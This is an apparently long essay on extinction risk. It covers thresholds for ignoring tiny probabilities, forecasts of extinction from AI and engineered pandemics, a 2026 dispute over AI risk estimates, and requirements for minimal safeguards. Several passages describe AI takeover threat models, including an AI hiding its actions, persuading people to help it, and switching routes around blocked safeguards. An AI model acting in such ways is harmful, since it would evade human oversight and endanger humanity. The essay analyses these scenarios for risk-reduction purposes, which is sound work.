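| Smallest worthwhile cut from the $400 billion bundle | 1 in 1,600 | Count | Count | Count |

Monton's threshold is so low that it barely affects the first view. It does not exclude Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point, which is 20 million times the threshold, or even the pint. The thresholds of Buffon and Condorcet would exclude both, but a government that used them would also ignore some risks that engineers routinely manage. *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging*, an October 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, notes that people have argued for years about how to answer the mugger but have said little about which threshold to use or why.

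The philosopher Nicholas Smith argued that there should be a threshold because nobody can calculate probabilities with perfect precision. A reasonable rule, he said, must therefore allow some margin of error around zero. Wilkinson objects that the same tolerance would apply to the edge of that margin. If you may ignore anything below 1 in a million, then under a tolerant rule you may also ignore 2 in a million, then 3 in a million, and eventually any probability.

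### Splitting a risk until it disappears

A harder problem for thresholds is that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely you describe it. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of an even chance of ten more happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, and each exact version has a probability below any threshold. A person who ignored every version would ignore all ten years. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) lists this among several faults of thresholds.

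The risk of extinction can be divided in at least three ways. One is by time, as the table shows for a yearly risk of 1 in a million. Under Condorcet's threshold, a government that plans one year at a time should ignore this risk forever, but one that plans seven years ahead should count it. Under Buffon's, a government would have to plan just over a century ahead before counting it. Under Monton's, only somebody who planned about a sixtieth of a second ahead should ignore it.

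A risk can also be split by cause. Suppose 1,000 unrelated dangers each have a 1-in-200,000 chance of ending humanity this century. Condorcet would dismiss every one, but together they add up to about 0.5%. Engineered pandemics are easy to divide this way, by pathogen, laboratory or terrorist group.

The third way is to divide the safeguard's effect among the people who pay for it. If $400 billion from 100 million taxpayers cuts the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and every dollar reduces it equally, then each taxpayer's $4,000 cuts it by 1 in 100 billion. Each taxpayer could dismiss their own contribution, although the whole programme's reduction is well above Buffon's threshold.

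The obvious repair is to add up the small probabilities before applying the threshold. Pruss (2022), a philosopher who defends a version of discounting, would apply it to whole policies instead of single decisions, so that a small chance counts if it comes up often enough. This solves the problems of the yearly risk and the taxpayers if people agree on where a policy begins and ends. But a government that treats each laboratory inspection as a separate policy will still conclude that no single inspection matters.

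Beckstead and Thomas describe a more exact repair, which they call tail discounting. It ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends of the ranking, except to break ties. If extinction is the worst outcome, it counts as long as its total probability from all causes is above the threshold, and splitting that probability among pathogens makes no difference. But a chance of creating 10^80 lives that is a trillionth of a percent below the threshold is then no better than a chance of creating one life that is just above it. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any exact procedure for deciding which small chances to ignore will either bring back fanatical verdicts or produce circular preferences.

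Even without splitting, a threshold leads to poor decisions about the risks below it. Barrington points out that someone who counts a risk as zero will not care whether it becomes much smaller, or whether the outcome at those odds is bad or far worse. A government that ignored a 1-in-200,000 chance of extinction would not pay a dollar to make it a thousand times smaller.

Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, concludes that discounting tiny probabilities would not defeat longtermism. She considers three arguments that it would. The first is that extinction risks are too small to count, but on most published estimates the total for this century is far above any of the thresholds. The second is that a vast future is itself improbable, so discounting leaves too few future people to care about. At a constant risk of 20% per century, humanity has less than a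 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving 42 centuries, so Buffon would ignore everything from then on, but those later centuries supply only about a ten-thousandth of the future's expected value. The third is that no single person is likely to make a difference, which is the problem of the taxpayers again. This may trouble a donor, but it has less force for a government, which decides on the whole programme.

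### Are the three threats like muggings?

Many defenders of safeguards think Pascal's mugger is irrelevant to their case. According to *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 LessWrong post, people have come to use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines low odds with high stakes, which was not its original meaning. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* compares such arguments with safety engineering. Pilots train for emergencies that most will never face. Buildings collapse perhaps once per million building-years, partly because inspectors check each one, even though a single careless inspection would almost never cause a collapse. People admire this diligence and do not think anyone has tricked the inspectors. The EA Forum's page on *Pascal's mugging* makes a similar comparison with voting, where one person rarely decides the result but many people together do.

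A defender of safeguards can give this reply without answering the mugger. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* suggests that a theory of choice may work well in general and fail only at extremely low probabilities and extremely high values, much as Newton's mechanics fails at very high speeds. A 1-in-a-million risk is ten billion times more likely than the mugger's promise, so it may be well within the range where multiplying probability by value works.

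The comparison with engineering leaves out the fact that engineers learn their probabilities from accidents. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes a low objective chance, like that of a long run of sixes with fair dice, from a low credence that only reflects how little somebody knows. The epistemic defence allows people to round down the second kind. If that is right, a well-measured 1 in 150 million could deserve more attention than a guess of 1 in a million. So the reply holds only if a threat's probability is large enough and the evidence for it is something like the evidence that insurers and safety regulators use.

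Many published estimates of the chance that misaligned AI causes extinction or a similar catastrophe are several per cent or more, hundreds of times above even Buffon's threshold. The objection that these estimates are invented is serious, but it has nothing to do with small probabilities and would apply equally to an invented estimate of 50%. Tiny probabilities arise only when one asks how much a particular project would reduce the risk. The AI part of Shulman and Thornley's bundle would pay for itself if it cut the risk by 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 67,000. Buffon would ignore a cut that small, though Condorcet would not. It seems odd to reject $10 billion of spending on a danger of several per cent because the cut is so small, and odder still that combining it with the rest of the bundle would make it acceptable.

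Whether the objection applies to engineered pandemics depends on which estimate one accepts. The Oxford survey's 2% chance of extinction by 2100 is far too high to count as a Pascal's mugging. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate of 1.4 in a million per year, about the rate at which buildings collapse, is at least extrapolated from real attacks. Their lowest estimate from laboratory research, 1.6 in a million for a whole century, is nearly a hundred times smaller and depends partly on a guess. A government can buy protective equipment or monitor wastewater without settling which estimate is right, because these measures also help against ordinary outbreaks. The objection about tiny probabilities applies only to measures that would be useless in anything short of extinction.

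The chance that a natural asteroid impact will end humanity this century is tiny, but it can be estimated from the record of past impacts, much as an insurer would estimate a risk. Deliberate redirection has no such record, so its probability has to be estimated by multiplying the chances that somebody acquires the technology, wants to kill everyone, finds a large enough asteroid and moves it for years without being stopped. Balfour's mugger reached one in a quadrillion by the same method, and although the true figure for redirection is presumably much higher, nobody can check it.

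The shops in Balfour's story are an even closer parallel. A deflection system that halved the natural risk would lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 300 million. If the same technology raised the chance of a deliberate extinction-level impact by more than that, building it would make humanity less safe. No one can measure a probability that small with the evidence now available.

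## How likely extinction is, and whether anyone can know

Published estimates of extinction risk are much higher for engineered pandemics and AI than for asteroids, but nobody has measured these risks either. The estimates come from individual judgement, surveys and forecasting contests. For both threats, the highest estimate is more than a hundred times the lowest.

### The main estimates

Ord reached the figures in *The Precipice* by weighing the arguments himself. He attributes about 10 percentage points of his 1 in 6 estimate to AI and about 3 to engineered pandemics.

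The most elaborate attempt to collect judgements of the risk was a tournament in 2022. For months, 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds, with prizes for persuasive arguments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The organisers counted any fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% for experts and 9% for superforecasters.

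For AI, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, who answered three versions of the question about extinction or disempowerment. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, whose median answer was between 40% and 60%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, said he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade.

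| Who | Date and method | Outcome | Period | Chance from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020, own judgement | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 10% |
| Tournament, AI experts | 2022, forecasts after debate | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 2022, forecasts after debate | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers | 2023, survey | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None stated | 5% (mean 16%) |
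| AI researchers, asked about loss of control | 2023, survey | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None stated | 10% (mean 19%) |
| AI researchers, given a time limit | 2023, survey | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 100 years | 5% (mean 14%) |
| Metaculus users | 2026, online forecasts | Extinction or near-extinction | By 2100 | About 3% (mean) |
| Harvard audience | 2026, survey | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None stated | 40–60% |
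| Hubinger | 2026, own judgement | Death of all humans | 10 years | Over 10% |

(Group figures are medians unless marked.)

Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* compares the tournament's disease forecasts with earlier ones. The estimates below are mainly about engineered pathogens. For natural pathogens, the tournament's biological-risk experts gave only a 0.01% chance of extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.0018%.

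| Who | Date and method | Outcome | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020, own judgement | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 3.3% |
| Oxford conference | 2008, survey | Extinction | By 2100 | 2% |
| Tournament, biological-risk experts | 2022, survey after debate | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 1% |
| Metaculus users | 2021, online forecasts | Death of over 95% of humanity | By 2100 | 0.17% |
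| Tournament, superforecasters | 2022, survey after debate | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 0.01% |

Asteroids add little to anyone's estimate of the total risk of extinction. Ord puts the chance that one wider than a kilometre will hit Earth this century at 1 in 120,000, and most such impacts would leave survivors.

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because people were estimating different things. Ord's figures include a collapse without recovery, and the AI researchers' figures include disempowerment. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that "existential catastrophe" is a poor thing to estimate because the term has values built into it. On Bostrom's original definition, a billion years of sustainable and fair living without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe. Two people who expect the same future could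 therefore disagree about the probability of existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study extinction and collapse separately from the question of what makes a future good, and to let a wider public decide which risks are worth taking.

They also criticise the field for assessing threats one at a time with simple models, whereas specialists in natural disasters consider a society's vulnerability too. The published figures could add up to a total that is too low rather than too high, because a list of separate threats may leave out the ways in which they make each other worse.

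The wording of survey questions affects researchers' estimates more than it should. Losing control of AI is one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet researchers asked about loss of control gave a median of 10%, while those asked about AI in general gave 5%. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the change in wording apparently doubled the median. Adding a limit of 100 years should have lowered the estimates, but the median stayed the same.

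The tournament's organisers found a far larger effect when they surveyed the general public. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for extinction, while people who answered in odds, after seeing different examples, gave a median of about 1 in 15 million. One of the institute's employees thought the effect would be smaller among experts and superforecasters, because most of the experts had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would matter.

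The estimates also depend on who takes part. About 42% of the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats extinction as a major concern. Roughly half of the experts dropped out. The 1% in the table is the median estimate of only seven biological-risk experts who completed the final survey. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about the dangers of AI, so its answers are weak evidence of what other people believe.

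Some people who worry about AI think that others are unworried because they haven't heard the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives this view some support, reporting a survey in which many AI experts knew little about the basic concepts of AI safety. Growiec and Prettner summarise the same research as finding two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

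But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the tournament hardly moved either side. The most and least worried participants agreed about most of what would happen in the short run, so evidence from the next few years may not settle the matter. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear war, which suggests that part of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is in general.

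The superforecasters' good record covers predictions of up to about two years, so it may not carry over to forecasts of extinction. Their forecasts also date from just before the release of ChatGPT. They expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, while the experts expected $65 million, and GPT-4 already seems to have cost about $60 million. When the organisers asked them to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, their estimate of extinction from AI more than quadrupled. AI has advanced a great deal since they made these forecasts, so by their own reasoning their estimate of 0.38% is probably too low now.

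### Why extinction is harder than mass death

The two groups disagree much less about catastrophes than about extinction. The biological-risk experts put the chance of an engineered pathogen killing at least a tenth of humanity at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.8%, about a fourfold difference. Their estimates for extinction differed by a factor of a hundred. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe is crude, but it suggests that the experts expected one such catastrophe in three to end in extinction, and the superforecasters one in eighty. Their dispute is mostly about what happens after hundreds of millions of people have died. It matters much more to people who value safeguards for the sake of future generations than to people who count only those now alive.

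RAND's 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, examined this last step for AI. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to all of humanity, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread. The team studied whether AI could kill everyone and left aside whether it would try.

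The researchers considered three ways AI might cause extinction: nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, they thought the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. Pandemics were a plausible threat, though some communities would isolate themselves. Ordinary climate change would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But the team thought that other greenhouse gases, much more powerful than carbon dioxide, could make the whole planet uninhabitable if AI got enough of them produced without anyone stopping it. The researchers therefore could not confirm their hypothesis for pandemics or climate change.

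Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard for AI to cause but is not absurd. The AI would need all of the following:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going after human society had collapsed

The Sociable, a technology news site, quotes the study as saying that extinction in these scenarios would not be plausible unless an actor was "intentionally seeking that outcome". This is a good reason to doubt that AI would wipe out humanity by accident through a war or an outbreak. It is less reassuring about a system much more capable than the people who studied the problem, since such a system might combine several methods or find one they had not thought of. The study's conclusion also does not cover ÓhÉigeartaigh's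 example of an AI that remakes the environment for its own purposes, indifferent to whether people survive.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise insist that evidence of serious harm is not evidence of extinction. For extinction to happen, some AI-related process has to cause harm, spread around the world and defeat efforts to stop it, and the survivors have to be unable to recover. Each step needs its own argument, and they decline to estimate the overall probability. They treat permanent disempowerment separately, because people could gradually lose control by handing over more and more decisions, without anybody dying. The obstacles RAND describes would not prevent that. Somebody who accepts RAND's findings should therefore give a lower figure for extinction, but could still agree with the AI researchers' 5%, which covers both extinction and permanent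 disempowerment.

Ord's 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics looks high when divided into steps in the same way. A pathogen able to kill nearly everyone must be biologically possible. Somebody must learn how to make it, and somebody must be willing and able to release it. Public health measures must then fail everywhere, and so must medicine. If each of these five steps had an even chance, the product would be 1 in 32, close to Ord's figure.

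Critics think several steps are much less likely than that. The Black Death killed up to half the people in parts of Europe, and invasion and disease killed up to 90% in parts of the Americas, but people survived in both places. If 7,000 people are enough to continue the species, a pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity to cause extinction. Hardly any group wants such a result, and a government has little use for a weapon that would also kill its own citizens. If each step has a 20% chance, the product falls to about 1 in 3,000.

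Such a calculation can also give too low a probability. The steps are not independent, since a group capable of designing the pathogen would also try to make medicine fail. More than one group might try within a century. Ord's figure also includes a collapse from which the survivors never recover, which would require fewer deaths than extinction.

### What the record of biological attacks shows

Past attacks seem to support the sceptics. Williams reports that, by most forecasters' count, no terrorist attack with a biological weapon had killed even 1,000 people. States have killed more people, notably Japan in its attacks on China during the Second World War, but no biological weapon is suspected of killing 100,000. The Aum Shinrikyo cult's successful attacks used nerve agents, which are chemical weapons, rather than anthrax. Many forecasters thought that biological weapons were too hard to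 aim to be much use.

But the record is weak evidence about a danger as rare as the one Ord describes. If his 1 in 30 per century had applied for the past 80 years, there would still have been a 97% chance of no catastrophe. With the superforecasters' 0.01%, the chance would have been almost 100%. Both estimates make a quiet 80 years very likely, so the record gives hardly any reason to prefer one to the other. It is better evidence about smaller attacks. If attacks that killed 100,000 people had been happening about once every twenty years, there would have been only a 2% chance of seeing none in 80 years.

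The experts' forecasts are hard to reconcile. Their median forecast was that no biological attack would kill 100,000 people by 2050, yet they gave a 1% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause extinction by 2100. Williams suggests that they may not have connected the two questions, or may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. They may also have expected most of the danger to come after 2050.

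Forecasters had more historical evidence about natural disease. Most started from a past rate of about 0.3% a year for pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. They then lowered that chance to account for vaccines, antibiotics and better public health, to 3.6% among superforecasters and 8.1% among experts.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

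Very low estimates have a different weakness. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when scientists calculate the probability of a disaster, they give the probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so you think there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw. Even if it does, disaster is unlikely, and you put that at 1 in 1,000 too. Then

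P(X) = (10^−9 × 0.999) + (10^−3 × 10^−3) ≈ 10^−9 + 10^−6.

The resulting probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so lowering the report's figure would barely change the result. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a collider risk below 10^−40. Applying the same two doubts to his figure would still give a probability of one in a million.

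The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. The mistake can also be in the model or the underlying theory. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was only 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it from within.

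A flaw in an ordinary estimate might equally mean that the danger is lower than stated, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room below it. Ord and colleagues also apply their argument to itself. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take the report at face value, the probability in the example is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

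### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Their test case was a real dispute about particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in the United States in 2000, some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter into more of its own kind until it consumed the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, yet the Moon and the stars are still there. One group calculated from this that the risk was less than 2 in a billion for each year the collider ran.

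The calculation took about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%. The bound of 2 in a billion could then hold only if the chance of disaster, given that the argument was wrong, was below about 1 in 1.5 million. The argument did have a gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out when RHIC had been running for five years. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is not good evidence that such planets are safe. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and got a lower figure, less than one in a trillion per year, but their correction could also be wrong.

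Kent (2003) argued in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that no government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, and that a gamble with the same expected number of deaths is at least as bad. The scientists' bound on the risk of destroying the Earth was 2 in 100 million over the collider's planned ten years, which amounts to 120 expected deaths in a world population of 6 billion. Another group's more cautious bound amounts to 60,000 expected deaths. The scientists had also said that their bound made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. If the true risk were equal to the bound, the Earth would have a 63% chance of being destroyed in that time.

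Kent stresses that these numbers are upper limits. The true risk may well be zero, and physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think so, but Kent disputes that the limits alone were reassuring. For comparison, British rules on nuclear waste aimed to keep the risk of events that might kill about five people below one in a million per year. With 6 billion people at stake, keeping expected deaths equally low would require a risk below about 10^−15 per year. Critics answered that this standard ignores the benefits of the research and would stop a great deal of science. Kent partly accepts the point about benefits but replies that they give a reason to take a risk without making it negligible.

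The safety case for the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, was stronger because it rested on three arguments, all of which would have to be wrong for the Earth to be in danger. The first was that any black holes the collider made would evaporate. The second was that if they did not evaporate, they would also be unable to lose their electric charge, and any danger from charged ones would already have been evident from cosmic rays. The third was that even if both of these arguments failed, the survival of dense stars showed that black holes would grow too slowly to matter. Ord and colleagues welcomed this but still wanted more work. If there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that the case was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15% to keep expected deaths under 1,000, and nobody had shown that it was.

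The same formula has less effect on high estimates. Suppose an argument that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction is 50% likely to be sound, and that without it you would put the risk at 0.1%. The combined figure is about 5%. To bring it down to 0.2%, you would have to be 99% sure that the argument was wrong. Doubts about an argument can multiply a tiny estimate by a thousand, but they reduce a large one only in proportion to the doubt. A sceptic about AI risk therefore has to do more than show that the argument for danger is uncertain.

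### The dispute of September 2026

That case became front-page news when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September 2026, after three years training models there and at OpenAI. As Tom's Hardware reported in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Hubinger then estimated the chance at more than 10% and gave an assurance that Anthropic was trying its best. Other well-known estimates soon circulated again, including 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

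Ord had also said 10%, but for a whole century. If the danger is spread evenly, Hubinger's figure implies a risk of about 1% a year, compared with Ord's 0.1%. At 1% a year, humanity would have only about a one in three chance of surviving a century.

In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the data journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) calls the probability of extinction from AI "a hunch with a percent sign". Rain forecasts draw on physics and long records, and the odds of a plane crash come from a century of flights, but AI has never caused an extinction and there is no agreed way to calculate the chance that it will. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued earlier that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge or models that make their hunches better than anybody else's. Shendruk also argues that taking the median of many guesses, which ranged from 0% to about 75% in the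 2022 tournament, only produces another guess. Even the survey of 2,778 AI researchers includes a warning that such experts are not accurate forecasters.

Shendruk also suspects that talk of extinction benefits the AI industry and distracts people from present harms, such as fraud with faked videos. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, notes that AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. A company might gain from making its product sound powerful, but that motive hardly explains why Coxon resigned.

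Benthall mainly objects that the claim is too vague to put a probability on. In many scenarios, AI kills people by helping somebody make a virus or start a nuclear war, and virologists and nuclear experts are the ones who know whether that is feasible. If a virus that could kill everyone is possible, somebody might invent it later without AI. The proper measure of AI's danger would then be how much it adds to a risk that exists anyway, and the 10% figure does not separate that increase from the existing risk.

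The political scientist Seva Gunitsky takes a milder position in *We're all going to die?* (2026). Gunitsky regards extinction by AI as a matter of deep uncertainty because there are no past cases to count, and argues that treating the estimates like lottery odds creates an "illusion of precision". But Gunitsky thinks people may still use percentages to express how confident they are, and that the danger deserves attention even if the odds are minuscule.

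### Can a government avoid giving a number?

The usual reply to people who think governments should ignore these estimates is that governments cannot avoid making a judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large trials to rely on, but NASA still had to choose between launching and waiting. Doing nothing about a risk is also a choice, so governments have to decide using whatever rough probabilities are available.

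A government that declines to estimate an unprecedented risk can still imply an estimate when it decides what to fund. The AI part of Shulman and Thornley's bundle would cost $10 billion and, on their pessimistic figures, would pay for itself if it cut the decade's risk by 0.0015 percentage points. Suppose a government thinks the money would remove 1% of the risk from AI. If it rejects the proposal as too expensive, it is acting as though the decade's risk were below 0.15%.

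However, a government may reject the proposal for other reasons, such as doubt that the money would do any good. And even if every decision implies some estimate, that doesn't make Hubinger's 10% better informed than anyone else's 1%. It means only that people who dismiss all the numbers should say which side of the threshold they think the risk is on.

That may be enough for cheap safeguards. The table spreads each estimate evenly over its period and shows how much of the AI risk the $10 billion would have to remove.

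| Estimate of the risk from AI | Risk per decade | Share of it that $10 billion must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.05% | 3% |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Ord, 2020 | 1.05% | 0.14% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | 10% | 0.015% |

The estimates differ by a factor of 200, but the spending could be worthwhile on any of them if it removed 3% of the danger. If it removed only 0.1%, it would be worthwhile only on Hubinger's estimate. Nobody asked the tournament's forecasters how much any safeguard would reduce the danger. They had to give a single probability that accounted for the policies they expected, and Williams suggests asking for separate probabilities under different policies in future tournaments.

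## What a minimal set of safeguards must achieve

Even with perfect estimates of extinction risk, a government would have to decide how much protection is enough. There is no agreed definition of "enough", but a workable one is the minimal safeguard set, which brings total extinction risk below a stated level. "Minimal" here means the least total sacrifice, counting both money spent and benefits given up, rather than the fewest safeguards. A worldwide ban on biological research, for example, would be a single safeguard, but people would lose the benefits of that research. This definition leads to five requirements.

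### It must lower the total risk

Safeguards can work perfectly against one danger and barely change the chance of extinction. Suppose that misaligned AI has a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year and engineered pandemics have a 0.03% chance, which is close to Ord's estimates. Suppose also that asteroids, natural and redirected together, have a 1 in 100 million chance. (The asteroid figure is only an illustration.)

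| Threats removed | Total risk per year | Chance of extinction within a century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.130001% | 12.2% |
| Asteroids | 0.13% | 12.2% |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.100001% | 9.5% |
| Half of the risk from AI | 0.080001% | 7.7% |
| All of the risk from AI | 0.030001% | 3.0% |
| AI and engineered pandemics | 0.000001% | 1 in a million |

Eliminating the asteroid threat would lower the century's extinction risk by less than one in a million. Cutting the AI risk by one percent would lower the total a thousand times as much. More sceptical forecasters put all the risks lower but in the same order. The superforecasters' estimate for AI was 38 times their estimate for engineered pandemics.

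If the stated level were one in a million per year, the AI risk would have to fall more than 1,000-fold and the pandemic risk more than 300-fold. Asteroids would account for only 1% of the allowed risk, so a minimal set would not need asteroid safeguards, though a cheap search for asteroids might still be worth its cost.

### It must block every path to extinction

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into three stages. Something has to start a catastrophe, the catastrophe has to reach a global scale, and it then has to kill the last survivors or prevent them from recovering. Let c be the chance that the catastrophe starts, g the chance that it then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. The probability of extinction is

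p = c × g × e.

Prevention lowers c, response lowers g, and resilience lowers e. If c is 20%, g is 10% and e is 5%, then p is 0.1%, and halving any of the three halves p to 0.05%. Planners should therefore look for the factor they can halve most cheaply and focus less on percentage points. A four-point cut lowers p by a fifth if it takes c from 20% to 16%, but by four-fifths if it takes e from 5% to 1%.

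A factor close to 100% is often very hard to halve. Once a large asteroid has hit, for example, almost nothing can keep the damage local. The table adapts the classification by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues to the three threats.

| Threat | How it starts | How it becomes global | How it reaches the last survivors | Stage where safeguards can do least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected asteroid | Somebody intends it | All at once, on impact | Dust stops crops from growing | Response |
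| Engineered pandemic | Somebody releases a pathogen | It spreads from person to person | People carry it with them | None stands out |
| Misaligned AI | Developers fail to foresee it | A sudden gain in ability gives it great power | It seeks them out | Resilience |

Safeguards against asteroids must prevent the impact or feed the survivors, and safeguards against AI must work almost entirely before the system has taken control. Safeguards against a pandemic can work at all three stages.

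Blocking one step stops only the routes that pass through it, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that other routes and shared weaknesses may remain. Terrorists, and possibly AI systems, can switch to another route when one is blocked, but a natural asteroid cannot. If an AI system had five equally likely ways to kill everyone, closing one would remove at most a fifth of the risk, and less if the system could switch to another.

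Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending on all three stages, mainly because the cheapest improvements at any one stage soon run out, but they add that this applies only to fairly large budgets. Even for a minimal set of safeguards, the possibility of error is a reason to have more than one barrier against each threat. Suppose engineers calculate that a single barrier fails once in 1,000 times, but there is a 1% chance that they are wrong and the barrier is useless. Its overall failure rate is then about 1.1%. Three independent barriers that each fail once in ten times, with the same doubt about each, all fail together only 0.13% of the time.

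This calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently, but one disaster can weaken several at once. In the deadliest accident in aviation, two planes collided on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many planes to Tenerife that some had to taxi along the runway used for take-off.

### It must be ready in time

An outbreak that doubles every four days grows about a thousandfold in 40 days. If a government starts to build its response at 1,000 infections and takes 40 days, it will face about a million infections by the time it is ready. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend detecting such threats early, keeping the ability to respond at all times, and making plans that the disaster cannot disable. For instance, a plan for a power cut should not exist only on a computer.

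An asteroid impact allows no response at a smaller scale, so any food reserves must be in place beforehand. Defences against a stealth infection must be too.

### It must remove more risk than it adds

The smaller a threat is, the less a safeguard against it can increase other dangers before it does net harm. On the figures above, a system that removed the whole asteroid threat would do net harm if it raised any other danger by more than 1 in 100 million per year, and the ability to deflect asteroids may itself be such a danger. A safeguard that removed 2% of the AI risk could add 1 in 100,000 per year elsewhere and still do a thousand times more good than removing the asteroid threat.

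Rules, like machines, can create risks. A law that punishes laboratories for accidents gives them a reason to be careful, but also to hide any accidents that happen. Travel restrictions can slow an epidemic, but they can also slow research on a treatment.

### It must last

Suppose a set of safeguards reduces the total annual risk from 0.13% to one in a million, but lapses one year in ten because a government cuts its budget or a treaty expires. If the old risk returns in full during those years, the average annual risk is about 130 in a million, or 130 times the target. To keep the average within twice the target, the safeguards could lapse only about one year in 1,300.

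No government can promise to keep the risk of extinction very low. When that is the target, how often safeguards lapse matters more than how well they work at their best. This favours protections that survive some neglect over those that must be renewed every year.

### How low is low enough

One possible target is the risk that humanity has always faced from nature. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used how long humans have survived to estimate how high that risk could be, assuming it is the same every year. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk were 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be 10%, so the true risk is probably lower still. The bound of 1 in 870,000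 that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites comes from applying the same 10% threshold to the 2 million years since the genus *Homo* appeared.

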